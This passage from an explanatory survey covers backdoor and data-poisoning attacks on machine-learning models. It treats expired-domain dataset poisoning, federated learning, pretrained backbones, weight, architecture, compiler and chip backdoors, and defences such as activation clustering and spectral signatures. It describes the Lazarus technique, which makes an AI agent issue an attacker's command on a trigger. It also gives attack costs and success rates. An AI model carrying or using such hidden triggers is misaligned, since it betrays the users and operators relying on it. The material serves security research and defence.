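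The largest image datasets are distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, has about 400 million addresses with captions, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the pictures. Whoever owns an address can change the picture there without changing the list. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them. An attacker who buys some of these domains can serve new pictures to everyone who downloads the dataset from then on. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the people who train on the dataset see different pictures from the ones its compilers saw.

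At 2023 prices, $60 a year would buy enough expired domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. For $1,000, the share ranged from at least 0.01% of some of the newest datasets to at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, an older set of celebrity faces. Older lists contain more expired domains, but domains can also expire while a list is being compiled. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and $1,000 would have bought control of about 0.1% of it on the day of its release.

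These shares are far below the poisoning rates in most experiments, although 40,000 is a large number of pictures. Nobody has settled whether the number of poisoned pictures or their share of the training data matters for image classifiers, so it is unclear whether 40,000 would be enough to plant a trigger among 400 million. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier attacks on uncurated data that worked at rates as low as 0.001%. The attacker can't change the captions but can pick domains whose captions already suit their purpose.

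To test the effect without harming anyone, the team replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model that matches images to text. The attack made the model mislabel one particular picture in 60% of attempts. In a similar test, it made a safety filter flag a chosen picture in over 90% of attempts. Both tests used targeted poisoning, so they show that an affordable amount of poison can work at this scale, but not that it can plant a trigger backdoor.

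People still download these lists. Carlini and colleagues bought some of the expired domains, logged the requests for pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Wikipedia requires a different approach because its editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But many text datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and the snapshot program reaches each article at a predictable time. A malicious edit made just before that time stays in the snapshot even if an editor soon reverts it on the live site.

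Carlini and colleagues recommended that maintainers publish a cryptographic hash of every picture, a short code that changes if the file does. Since the paper's first release, six of the ten datasets in the study have adopted their recommendations for such checks, and the team has supplied a patch for the most popular download program. But three large datasets that came out later (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) have no hashes.

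Checking hashes also means discarding a lot of data. By August 2022, about 183 million pictures in LAION-400M had changed measurably since the list's release, apparently mostly for innocent reasons such as resizing. A trainer who insisted on exact matches would have had to discard at least 45% of the dataset to stop an attack on 0.01% of it. A hash also doesn't help if the attacker poisoned the picture before the maintainer first downloaded it.

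### Participants in federated learning

In federated learning, many devices or organisations train one shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a central server sends the current model to a random selection of participants. Each of them trains it on their own data and returns only the change in the weights. The server then adds a weighted average of those changes to the model:

$$G_t = G_{t-1} + \sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,\Delta_{i,t}$$

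Here $G_t$ is the shared model after round $t$, $K$ is the number of participants in the round, $\Delta_{i,t}$ is the change participant $i$ sends back, and $w_i$ is that participant's share of the round's data.

In federated learning, a malicious participant controls their own data and update, and sees the current model whenever the server selects them. The server can't look at anyone's data, because federated learning is designed to keep it private. The server can look for strange updates, unless the system uses secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the sum of the updates.

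Few federated learning systems seem well prepared for poisoning. In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared 14 platforms and simulators and listed a defence against poisoning for only three. But they also think the research literature overstates the danger. Some attacks need 20 to 50% of the participants to be malicious, and in many papers the same attackers take part in every round, although a real server chooses participants at random.

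Suppose the server picks 10 of 100 participants each round. An attacker would need to control about 70 of the 100 to have at least four picked in 99% of rounds. An attacker who controls five would have at least one picked in about 42% of rounds, and usually only one. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues reran published attacks under more realistic conditions, the results varied a lot between datasets and were unstable over time. Several attacks stopped working or clearly lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

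A backdoor that gets in is stored in the shared weights. The server's operator could remove it by training from scratch without the malicious participant, but would first have to identify that participant.

### Outsourced trainers and publishers of pretrained models

An outsourced trainer, the attacker in BadNets, has much more power. They control the data, the training settings and the final weights, so they know everything about the model. The customer can measure the model's accuracy, and *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) adds that she can cluster its representations or look for outliers among them. But she can't inspect the training itself. Even if the trainer hands over a clean dataset, she has only their word that they used it. Training a new model from scratch elsewhere would remove the backdoor, but it would mean doing the work she had paid to avoid.

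A publisher of pretrained models has the same control but usually knows less about the victim. The publisher releases a large network, called a backbone, and customers adapt it to their own tasks. A malicious publisher has to guess what those tasks will be and plant a backdoor that survives the adaptation.

*BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studies this attacker in visual prompt learning, a way to adapt a backbone with little compute. The customer doesn't change the backbone's weights. She learns a frame of pixels to add around every picture, which lets the backbone's existing classes stand in for her own. The attacker supplies the backbone and has data similar to hers, but can't influence how she learns the frame.

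After adaptation, a white patch in the corner of a picture produced the target class about 97 to 99% of the time in most tests. Before adaptation, only 0.10% of pictures with the patch received the target label, the same as with a clean backbone and about what chance would give among 1,000 classes. A customer who tests the model when she downloads it will therefore find it harmless. Learning the frame doesn't change the weights, so it can't remove the backdoor.

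The attack can lower a backbone's accuracy on its original task. One ResNet50 scored about 72%, compared with 76.15% for the clean version, and anyone who knew the published figure could have noticed the drop. The attacker also has to guess the customer's task fairly well. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues gave the attacker half of the dataset that the customer drew on. When the attacker instead used a different set of images of everyday objects, the attack still succeeded 97.64% of the time. With images of faces, it succeeded 79.26% of the time, but the adapted model classified only 11.5% of ordinary pictures correctly, too few for any customer to put it into service.

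### People who can edit stored weights

Editing the weights of a finished classifier, as Hong and colleagues did, requires write access to the stored file. An employee may already have it. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* notes that an outsider could get it through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, so a company that trains its own models is exposed too.

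Microsoft's Lazarus technique plants backdoors in language models rather than classifiers. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) edited fewer than ten neurons so that an AI agent, a language model that can run commands on a computer, would issue the attacker's command when a trigger appeared. When they used 23 example transcripts to fit the edit, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time on a model with 8 billion parameters but only 51% of the time on one with 27 billion. Using about 2,400 transcripts raised the larger model's rate to 83.7%. Neither model issued the command in tests without the trigger.

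Here the victim can inspect everything, but she can only find the backdoor if she looks after the edit. If she kept a trustworthy copy of the original weights, comparing it with the current weights will expose the change, and restoring it removes the backdoor without retraining. Without a copy, she has to look for unusual neurons. Zeng and colleagues had AI agents build a detector for this, which flagged 91.4% of the edited models and 9.7% of the untouched ones.

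### Authors of training code, architectures and compilers

Whoever writes the training code controls which loss training minimises, and could make the code add an attack loss during training, like the one that poisoned examples create. The dataset on disk would stay clean, so inspecting it would reveal nothing, and the victim's best chance of finding the attack is to read the code. Retraining with the same code would bring the backdoor back.

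In an architectural backdoor, the hidden rule is part of the network's wiring instead of its weights. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025) describes an extra branch beside the normal layers that outputs zero on ordinary inputs and overrides the classifier when it detects the trigger. The branch doesn't depend on learned weights, so its designer needs to know little about the training data.

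Retraining doesn't remove such a branch. Childress and colleagues report that Langford and colleagues reset all of a network's weights and trained it again on clean ImageNet pictures, and the architectural backdoor still succeeded 96.2% of the time. The success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell below 2% after the same treatment, which suggests that clean training from scratch erases a backdoor stored in the weights.

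The victim can examine the architecture but may not recognise a backdoor in it. In a user study by Langford and colleagues, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. Such a branch is even harder to notice in architectures designed automatically by software, because they are often complex enough to hide it.

A compiler, the program that translates a finished network into instructions for a particular machine, can add a backdoor after the network's source code and weights have been reviewed. In an attack called ImpNet, the compiler inserts a detector for a very specific input pattern and leaves accuracy on clean inputs unchanged. The source code and weights contain no trace of the detector, so the victim would have to examine the compiled program to find it. If she retrains the network and uses the same compiler, the compiler will insert the backdoor again.

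### Chip suppliers

Amgain, Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *HAMLOCK*, split a backdoor between the model and the chip it runs on. Their attacker works for a company that designs or makes specialised chips, and has full access to the model's weights because customers hand models over for installation. The attacker changes at most three neurons to respond unusually strongly to the trigger. One small circuit on the chip detects this response, and another then raises the target class's score.

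The altered model and the hardware circuits each have little effect without the other. On ordinary hardware, the model assigned at most 0.6% of triggered pictures to the target class. With the circuits, the one-neuron version had a 100% success rate on all four image datasets, and the three-neuron version had a success rate of 93 to 100%. Clean accuracy fell by less than three percentage points. Fine-tuning left the success rate at 100%, because the model already labels triggered pictures correctly without the circuits and so gives fine-tuning no error to fix.

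The victim can freely inspect the model file, but once the model is on the chip she can only feed it inputs and look at the outputs. Training a new model from scratch would erase the altered neurons, but it would not help much if she sent the new model to the same supplier. In one of the two scenarios that Amgain and colleagues consider, the victim trains a clean model and the manufacturer alters it during installation.

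Amgain and colleagues did not test their claim that the circuits are undetectable, and they judged hardware testing impractical. They estimated from a synthesised circuit design that the circuits add as little as 0.01% to the chip's area, and argued that normal manufacturing variation would hide this. Their threat model excludes general-purpose processors, so it applies mainly to custom chips in products such as cars and small connected devices.

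### The attackers compared

| Attacker | What they control | What they must know | What the victim can still inspect | Does clean retraining from scratch remove the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributor of training data | some examples, sometimes their labels | roughly what the classifier is for | the data, the training and the model | yes, if the poisoned examples are gone |
| Participant in federated learning | their own data and updates | the current shared model, which they receive | the shared model and usually the updates, but not the data | yes, without that participant |
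| Outsourced trainer | data, training and weights | the customer's task | the delivered model | yes, if someone else does it |
| Publisher of pretrained models | the backbone | the likely use, and similar data | the backbone and her own adaptation of it | yes, but few customers can afford it |
| Editor of stored weights | the weight file | the weights, and a few samples | the weights, and the originals if she kept them | yes, and so does restoring the originals |
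| Author of training code | the loss and what the network sees in training | how the code will be used | the code, the data and the model | only with different code |
| Author of an architecture or compiler | the operations the network performs | little about data or weights | the architecture and the compiled program | no |
| Chip supplier | the chip, and the weights installed on it | the weights and the chip's layout | the model file, but the finished device only through queries | only until the supplier alters the new model |

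### Getting the trigger to the classifier

An attacker can use a backdoor only when the classifier receives an input containing the trigger. How hard that is to arrange depends on who supplies the inputs. Spam filters and malware scanners accept input from strangers, so the attacker can submit the trigger directly. A hospital that classifies only scans from its own machines is a much harder target, because the attacker would need an insider or a trigger that occurs naturally in the scans.

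An attacker needs no digital access to present a trigger to a camera in a public place, because anyone can stand in front of it wearing the trigger. However, in Chen, Liu and colleagues' test, real glasses used as the trigger did not work reliably for everyone who tried them.

The person who plants a backdoor doesn't have to be the person who uses it. Planting one might take an engineer at a chip factory, but if the trigger is a certain style of sunglasses, anyone wearing them can use it. Such a trigger works like a password that the system's owner doesn't know exists. The planter can give or sell it to people who have never seen the model, but can't take it back, and anyone else who works out what it is can use it too.

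An attacker who poisons web-scale data can have trouble using the backdoor. Someone who buys expired domains doesn't know which companies will train on the images hosted there or what those companies will build. To use the backdoor, the attacker would have to find a deployed classifier that had learned to respond to the trigger, perhaps by trying it on one system after another. A chip supplier or an outsourced trainer, by contrast, knows who the customer is.

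Sometimes nobody has to deliver the trigger on purpose. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, an agent turns malicious when it sees the date 1 January 2027. In another, the trigger is the name of a code repository in the user's request, so the victim supplies it. For image classifiers, Amgain and colleagues suggest that a chip could wait until it has run for months or until certain weather occurs. However, the success rates above come from tests with small square patches, so they don't measure how well weather would work as a trigger.

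With a natural trigger, the attacker doesn't need access at test time but loses control over when the backdoor activates. The trigger also has to be common enough to occur when the attacker wants it and rare enough that testers don't come across it first. If a face recogniser checks 10,000 people a day and one in 1,000 wears the sunglasses the attacker chose, the system would misidentify about ten people a day as the same person, and somebody would probably investigate.

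### How realistic is the threat?

Vassilev and colleagues describe poisoning attacks as difficult to mount in practice. The three real attacks they document corrupted what a system learned, but they were not trigger backdoors because the resulting mistakes didn't depend on a secret pattern. In 2016, Twitter users taught Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, to post offensive messages within a day of its launch. Spammers sent huge numbers of emails to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Somebody submitted altered samples of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, so that classifiers would misclassify that family.

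No confirmed case of a trigger backdoor used against a deployed classifier seems to be public. This conclusion rests on separate statements about particular attacks, not on a systematic search of incident reports. Carlini and colleagues looked for domains with new owners and changed pictures, which would be signs of split-view poisoning. They found one such domain in CC-3M, a dataset of about three million captioned images, and it belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. They found none in LAION-400M. Carlini (2023) said in a talk about the work, *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, that some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared and that there were "almost no 'real' attacks".

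The newer attacks have no known victims either. According to Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model*, security researchers have no record of BadBone in deployed systems. Microsoft has not seen anyone use Lazarus. Amgain and colleagues cite documented backdoors in military chips but acknowledge that incidents involving neural network chips have not been widespread.

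Childress and colleagues come closest to claiming a real case. They write that "real-world evidence now exists" and cite a scanner from the security company Protect AI. The scanner examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. These figures are not counts of backdoors. Some of the flagged files contain a structure that resembles an architectural backdoor, but Childress and colleagues say no public analysis has shown that anyone can trigger one, and they treat these files as suspicious and unconfirmed.

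They also list a hijacked software component in test versions of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, and models on Hugging Face that contained malware. These incidents involved ordinary malicious code. Microsoft distinguishes such code from a backdoor in a model's weights, which is a response the model has learned. A malware scanner looks for malicious code, so there is no reason to expect it to detect a learned response.

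The malware incidents are still relevant because they show that attackers have already had enough access to plant a backdoor. The attackers had good reason to prefer malware, which can give them control of a machine as soon as somebody loads the file. A backdoored classifier is useful only to someone who knows where it is running, can get a triggered input to it and gains something from the wrong label. An attacker who can alter inputs may also be able to get the wrong label with an adversarial example, without planting anything.

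The lack of known cases is weaker evidence that backdoors are rare than it would be for most attacks, because a triggered mistake looks like any other mistake. Amgain and colleagues make this point about hardware, where a failure could pass for a random glitch. Still, if backdoors were widely used, some would probably have come to light through a careless attacker, a leaked trigger or an employee who talked. Trigger backdoors are most likely rare or absent in deployed classifiers today. The risk is highest where a supplier or insider knows the victim and one wrong label is very valuable, as it might be at a border checkpoint or in a malware scanner.

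## Why a secret trigger escapes ordinary testing

The customer in the first worked example accepted a backdoored model because none of her 10,000 test images contained the trigger. She would almost certainly have made the same decision with a larger test set of the same kind.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose she tests a road-sign reader on $n$ photographs of stop signs, drawn independently from ordinary traffic, and it reads every one correctly. If its true failure rate on such photographs is $p$, the chance of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that would still produce this record 5% of the time, she solves

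$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

This is the rule of three, which doctors also use. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet. By this rule, after 30,000 stop signs without a mistake, the customer can be 95% confident that the model misreads fewer than one in 10,000.

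That bound applies only to photographs like the ones she tested. Let $q$ be the share of ordinary photographs that happen to contain the trigger, $e$ the failure rate on the others, and $a$ the failure rate when the trigger is present. Then

$$p = (1-q)\,e + q\,a.$$

If $q$ is one in a billion and $a$ is 99%, the backdoor adds less than a billionth to $p$. By the same rule of three, she would need about $3/q$, or three billion, photographs for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. Her bound is still correct for ordinary stop signs, but the failure rate is 99% for a sign to which the attacker has added the trigger.

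Testing on pictures with rain, glare or blur doesn't help either, unless one of these effects happens to resemble the trigger. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, point out that a method based on a dataset can't discover a backdoor unless the dataset contains the trigger. They also tested 16 tools that highlight the parts of a picture behind a network's decision. Even on pictures that contained a trigger patch, most of the tools struggled to mark the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

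Triggers that are everyday objects are a partial exception, because test sets do contain them. One of the backdoors that Casper, Li and colleagues planted made a network label pictures containing a fork as cicadas, and it worked 30.8% of the time. Suppose ten of a customer's 10,000 test pictures contain a fork. The backdoor would then cause about three mistakes. If the network gets a quarter of its pictures wrong anyway, the customer would have to notice that about three of some 2,500 mistakes were pictures containing forks labeled as cicadas.

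### How many triggers there are to try

She could try adding triggers to the test pictures herself. Even if she somehow knew that the trigger was a square of 3 by 3 pixels, the number of candidates would be enormous. Each of the nine pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 27 values, and each value has 256 possible levels:

$$256^{27} = 2^{216} \approx 10^{65}.$$

On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels, the square can sit in $30 \times 30 = 900$ positions, which brings the total to about $10^{68}$ combinations. A computer that tried a billion a second would need about $3\times10^{51}$ years to test them all. A pattern that covers the whole picture, like the faint Hello Kitty, has 3,072 values instead of 27, which raises the total to about $10^{7398}$.

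These numbers depend heavily on what the defender assumes about the trigger. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) allowed only black and white pixels in their 3 by 3 triggers so that they could test the whole set. That left $2^9 = 512$ patterns, or 51 after they dropped rotations, mirror images and colour inversions. A defender could easily try all 512 patterns in all 900 positions, but she would miss a trigger that used a shade of orange.

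### Why the count overstates the difficulty

The count overstates how hard a trigger is to guess, because it assumes that only an exact match works, and networks also respond to approximate matches. Suppose, for illustration, that a 3 by 3 trigger works whenever each of its 27 values is in the correct half of its range, dark or bright. Then one pattern in $2^{27}$, or about 134 million, would activate the backdoor, and she could find one by random guessing in an afternoon.

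Real networks do accept approximate triggers. When Qiao and colleagues planted a 3 by 3 trigger and then repeatedly searched for patterns with the same effect, they found a continuous region of them. Many worked better than the original. A network trained on a checkerboard also responded to the inverted checkerboard and to some patterns in between. (Microsoft researchers reported in 2026 that approximate triggers can work on language models as well.)

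A defender who has the model's weights can search without guessing at random, by computing how a small change in each pixel value would alter the score of a given class. In a linear classifier, the patch adds $\sum_k w_k p_k$ to that score, where $p_k$ is the patch's $k$-th value, between 0 and 1, and $w_k$ is its weight for that class. The derivative with respect to $p_k$ is $w_k$. Setting $p_k$ to 1 wherever $w_k$ is positive and to 0 everywhere else gives the strongest possible patch in one step, using 27 derivatives instead of $10^{65}$ trials. In a deep network, the derivatives change as the patch changes, so the search takes many small steps and can get stuck on a weaker patch, but several detection methods use this kind of optimisation.

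Attackers can make both shortcuts less useful. In *BELT* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the attacker also poisons the training set with pictures that contain an incomplete trigger but keep their correct labels, so the network learns to ignore inexact triggers. They measure this as "exclusivity", which is 0% if even heavily distorted triggers work and 100% if only the exact trigger does. For a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, exclusivity rose from 0% to about 85 to 87%, while the attack success rate stayed close to 100%. For a Hello Kitty image blended into the picture, exclusivity rose only from 1% to between 16 and 20%.

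The patch figures reflect a modest change in distance. The largest distortion at which the trigger still worked fell from 7.76 units to 6.68 or 6.36, a reduction of 14% or 18%, depending on how much of the training the attacker controlled. But the patch has 108 values, and a region that shrinks by 14% in that many directions keeps only about a ten-millionth of its volume. The change was also large enough in practice to defeat several detection methods that rely on approximate triggers.

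### What a defender would have to rule out

An attacker needs one transformation $T$ and one target class $t$ for which the backdoor works. A defender who wants to declare a model free of backdoors has to show that

$$\max_{T\in\mathcal{T},\;t}\ \Pr_x\big[f(T(x))=t\big]$$

is small, where $x$ is an ordinary picture from outside class $t$, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of all transformations that might be a trigger. She doesn't know whether the trigger is a patch, a tint or a warp, where in the picture it goes, or which class it leads to.

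The defender can't let $\mathcal{T}$ contain every transformation. One of them replaces the whole picture with a photograph of a speed-limit sign, and a clean classifier will label the result "speed limit" every time. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, therefore define a trigger as a change that leaves the picture close to the original. They admit that for some triggers, such as warps, it isn't always possible to identify a distance measure under which the change is small. The attacker can choose a trigger outside $\mathcal{T}$ if the defender makes it too narrow, but if she makes it too wide, clean models will also fail the test, because some patterns fool untampered networks on many pictures.

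A trigger may also work on only one class of picture. Casper, Li and colleagues planted a green star that made their network label wallets as orangutans 98% of the time. They also added the star to training pictures of other classes without changing the labels, so that it would have no effect on those. ImageNet's 1,000 classes make 999,000 possible pairs of source and target class. Even if a tester guessed the star correctly and stamped it on random pictures, only about one in 1,000 would be a wallet.

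A failed search therefore rules out only the triggers it covered. Finding a backdoor takes less luck than one would expect from the counts, however, because any pattern that activates it is enough to reveal it. Abad, Franch and colleagues conclude from this that detection is easier than researchers had assumed.

### Three different things an attacker can hide

When people call a backdoor "hidden", they often don't say whether the attacker has hidden the trigger itself, the existence of the backdoor, or the trigger's presence in a particular picture.

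A defender can know that a network has a backdoor and still not know the trigger. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) gave entrants a network with four backdoors whose target classes were public, and asked them to identify the triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries identified all four, two identified three, and one identified only the spoon.

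Anyone who knows the trigger and can query the model can test for the backdoor by adding the trigger to a hundred pictures and checking whether they all get the same label. An attacker who wants to hide the backdoor's existence must therefore keep the trigger secret, but that may not be enough, because unusual weights or neurons could still expose the backdoor. Some cryptographic constructions aim to hide these signs too.

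An invisible trigger helps an attacker get altered pictures past human viewers, but it doesn't help hide the backdoor in the model. The yellow square in *BadNets* was plainly visible, yet a customer who tested the sign classifier had no way of knowing that the square would change its output.

Automatic measures of visibility can mislead. Abad, Franch and colleagues used one called LPIPS, which compares two pictures by their representations in a network. A score of 0 means the pictures are identical, and people can generally see a difference above 0.5. A white square in the corner of a CIFAR-10 picture scored 0.018, about the same as a faint Hello Kitty blend, even though anyone can see the square. It probably scores so low because it leaves nearly all of the picture unchanged.

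### The argument that no backdoor is secret

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020) argue in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken* that "there is no such thing as a secret backdoor", because anyone with the model can make their own trigger. They reject the assumption, made in most of the literature, that only the attacker has the trigger and so only the attacker can use the backdoor.

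They imagine a third party who has the trained classifier and some test pictures but neither the training data nor the original trigger. This person could start by computing adversarial examples, in the hope that the altered pixels will resemble the trigger. With an ordinary network the alterations mostly look like noise. Sun and colleagues therefore build a smoothed version of the classifier, which adds random noise $\delta$ to the picture, cleans it up with a denoising network $D$, and takes the most common answer over many repetitions:

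$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \Pr_\delta\big[f(D(x+\delta)) = c\big].$$

Fine-grained noise no longer fools the smoothed classifier, so an adversarial example has to contain larger features that a person can recognise. In poisoned classifiers, these often include dense spots of colour related to the trigger. A person picks out a suspicious spot, makes a patch from it, and tries it on other pictures.

They tested this on classifiers trained to distinguish two or five ImageNet classes. They planted the original trigger, a square of random colours, using three methods: BadNets, the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, and a hidden-trigger attack in which the trigger never appears in the training data. They compared their patches with triggers from Qiao and colleagues' search method and with random crops from the same adversarial examples.

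| Attack and number of classes | Original trigger | Patch made by a person | Search method of Qiao and colleagues | Random crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, 2 | 91.6% | 98.8% | 65.3% | 20.4% |
| BadNets, 5 | 72.6% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 11.0% |
| Hidden trigger, 2 | 94.0% | 99.8% | 54.9% | 14.9% |
| Hidden trigger, 5 | 74.6% | 82.3% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| Label-consistent, 2 | 90.0% | 93.8% | 35.9% | 8.2% |
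| Label-consistent, 5 | 59.0% | 67.9% | 40.1% | 18.0% |

The new patches had a higher success rate than the original in all six cases.

The margins may mean little, because the two-class tests used only 50 pictures and the 89.2% comes from the best of several patches. There is much stronger evidence that the patches worked about as well as the original.

Patches made in the same way caused few errors on clean ImageNet classifiers, which suggests that such patches don't fool every network. The check on TrojAI, a public collection of clean and poisoned classifiers, was weaker, because two clean classifiers labelled more than half of the patched pictures correctly, which leaves room for many mistakes. On poisoned TrojAI classifiers, the average success rate fell from 98.8% in the simplest round of the collection to 82.2% in the most complex of the four rounds tested, with 20 classifiers from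 each.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether people without their experience could tell poisoned classifiers from clean ones. They recruited 15 people who knew some machine learning but were unfamiliar with backdoors, and split them into three groups of five. Each participant saw 10 labelled classifiers and then judged 50 more, all from the simplest TrojAI round, as clean or poisoned. The group using the smoothed classifier was right 89% of the time, compared with 68% for the group using ordinary adversarial examples and 52% for the group using maps of the important regions in clean pictures. The first group's patches worked 97% of the time on poisoned classifiers and 6% on clean ones.

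Five people per group is a small sample, and 89% accuracy would be too low for general screening. If users misjudged 11% of both clean and poisoned models, and one model in 1,000 had a backdoor, they would raise more than 120 false alarms for every backdoor they found. The method as tested also requires the model's weights to compute adversarial examples, so a customer who can only send queries couldn't use it directly.

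### Beyond patches

All of these experiments used patch triggers. Sun and colleagues left out the TrojAI classifiers with photo-filter triggers, and say that their method doesn't directly apply to filters, warps, blends, watermarks or reflections.

Abad, Franch and colleagues later looked for alternative triggers in networks with patch, blended, warping and input-dependent backdoors. On CIFAR-10, the alterations they found made one standard network assign between 92 and 100% of pictures to the target class. This is weaker support than it seems, because they computed a separate alteration for every picture, whereas Sun and colleagues' patches worked on pictures that weren't used to make them. The search also used the original trigger, which a stranger wouldn't have, to find the direction in which that trigger shifts the network's representations.

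A simpler search without the trigger still succeeded on 97 to 99% of CIFAR-10 pictures for the patch, blended and warping backdoors, but on only 22% for the input-dependent one. Some or all of these successes may have had nothing to do with the backdoor, because clean networks are also vulnerable to adversarial examples and Abad, Franch and colleagues report no results for the same search on them. They say that a single alternative pattern that worked across many pictures would be the strongest evidence, and they leave that for future work.

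Studies of whether people can recognise the original trigger have had mixed results. Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 backdoors in an ImageNet network, using patches, natural objects and artistic styles as triggers for four each. They showed people pictures generated by various tools and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. With the best single tool, people were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. An entry in the 2024 competition did better, and Casper, Yun and colleagues concluded that people can now discover patch and natural-object triggers with the right tools, but that styles are still hard to find. Recognising a trigger is harder than the task Sun and colleagues set, because a patch can activate a backdoor without resembling the original.

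An attacker who knows about alternative triggers might be able to prevent them. *BELT* trains a network to ignore triggers that are close but not identical to the real one. Qiu and colleagues didn't test this training against a person inspecting a smoothed classifier, so their results don't show whether it would defeat that inspection.

When a patch trigger is planted by ordinary poisoning, keeping it secret is poor protection against someone who has the weights and searches for it. That person could be an auditor or a second attacker, so the victim may be exposed to more people than the one who planted the backdoor. An accuracy test would still miss the trigger, since the pictures Sun and colleagues constructed to find their patches would not appear in any ordinary test set.

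## Detecting poisoned and triggered inputs

An ordinary test set doesn't contain the trigger, but a defender may have access to inputs that do. If the attacker planted the backdoor by data poisoning, the trigger is usually somewhere in the training set. And each time the attacker uses the backdoor, the trigger is in the input that reaches the classifier. The methods below give every training example or every incoming input a suspicion score, and the defender discards whatever looks too suspicious. (A customer who receives only a finished model has no training set to search, and needs other methods to inspect the model.)

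### Activation clustering

A poisoned sign classifier labels a real speed-limit sign "speed limit" because it recognises the features of a speed-limit sign. It gives the same label to a stop sign with a yellow square because it recognises the square. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that this difference should show up in the representations. Their method has five steps:

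1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Record the activations of its last hidden layer for every training example.
3. Sort the examples by label.
4. Compress each example's activations to about ten numbers.
5. Divide each class into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres and assigns every example to the nearer one.

K-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a second network without the suspicious cluster and have it label the pictures in that cluster. The second network mostly gives clean pictures the same label they had before, but in the experiments with handwritten digits, it assigned 90 to 98% of the pictures in the poisoned clusters to the class they really came from.

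Comparing the sizes of the two clusters needs less computation. Clean classes never split more unevenly than 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison typically split 85 to 15. The researchers also tried a score for how well two clusters fit the data, but one class of road signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison.

When 10% of a digit class was poisoned, the clusters separated poisoned from clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead of the representations was only 58.6% accurate. The method also found all the poisoned examples in a set of road signs and in a set of film reviews, where the trigger was a nonsense signature at the end. It still worked when the researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class to test whether natural variety within a class would cause errors.

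In all these tests, poison made up 10 to 33% of the target class. If it made up only 1%, k-means could easily split the class by some natural difference instead, such as thick and thin handwriting.

The share within the target class is larger than the poisoning rate, because the attacker concentrates the poison in one class. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* (2026) gives the conversion. If the target class originally made up a fraction $q$ of the data, and the attacker relabels a fraction $p$ of the data to join it, the poisoned share of that class is

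$$\frac{p}{q+p}.$$

With ten equal classes, a poisoning rate of 1% makes the target class about 9% poison, and a rate of 0.1% makes it about 1% poison.

### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also compare representations within a class, but they give each example a score instead of dividing the class in two. Let $R(x_i)$ be the representation of example $x_i$ and $\bar R$ the average over its class. The defender subtracts $\bar R$ from every representation and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. The matrix's top right singular vector, $v$, is the direction in which the class is most spread out. The score of an example is its squared distance from the average along that direction:

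$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the highest-scoring examples from every class and retrains the network from scratch.

The method works if the poison is what spreads the class out most. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the class is poison, and the average poisoned representation differs from the average clean one by the vector $\Delta$. Then the covariance matrix of the whole class, which records its spread in every direction, is

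$$\Sigma = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_{\text{poison}} + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}.$$

The last term is the extra spread along the line between the two averages, and it shrinks almost in proportion to $\varepsilon$.

In an invented example, the averages of the clean and poisoned groups are 5 units apart. Both groups have a variance of 1 along the line between the averages, and a variance of 1.5 in some other direction because photographs of birds naturally differ. If 5% of the class is poison, the variance along the line is $1 + 0.05\times0.95\times25 \approx 2.19$. That exceeds 1.5, so $v$ points toward the poison. If 0.5% is poison, the variance along the line is about 1.12. That is less than 1.5, so $v$ points in the direction of natural variation, and the highest scores go to photographs of unusual birds.

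Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2 \ \ge\ \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

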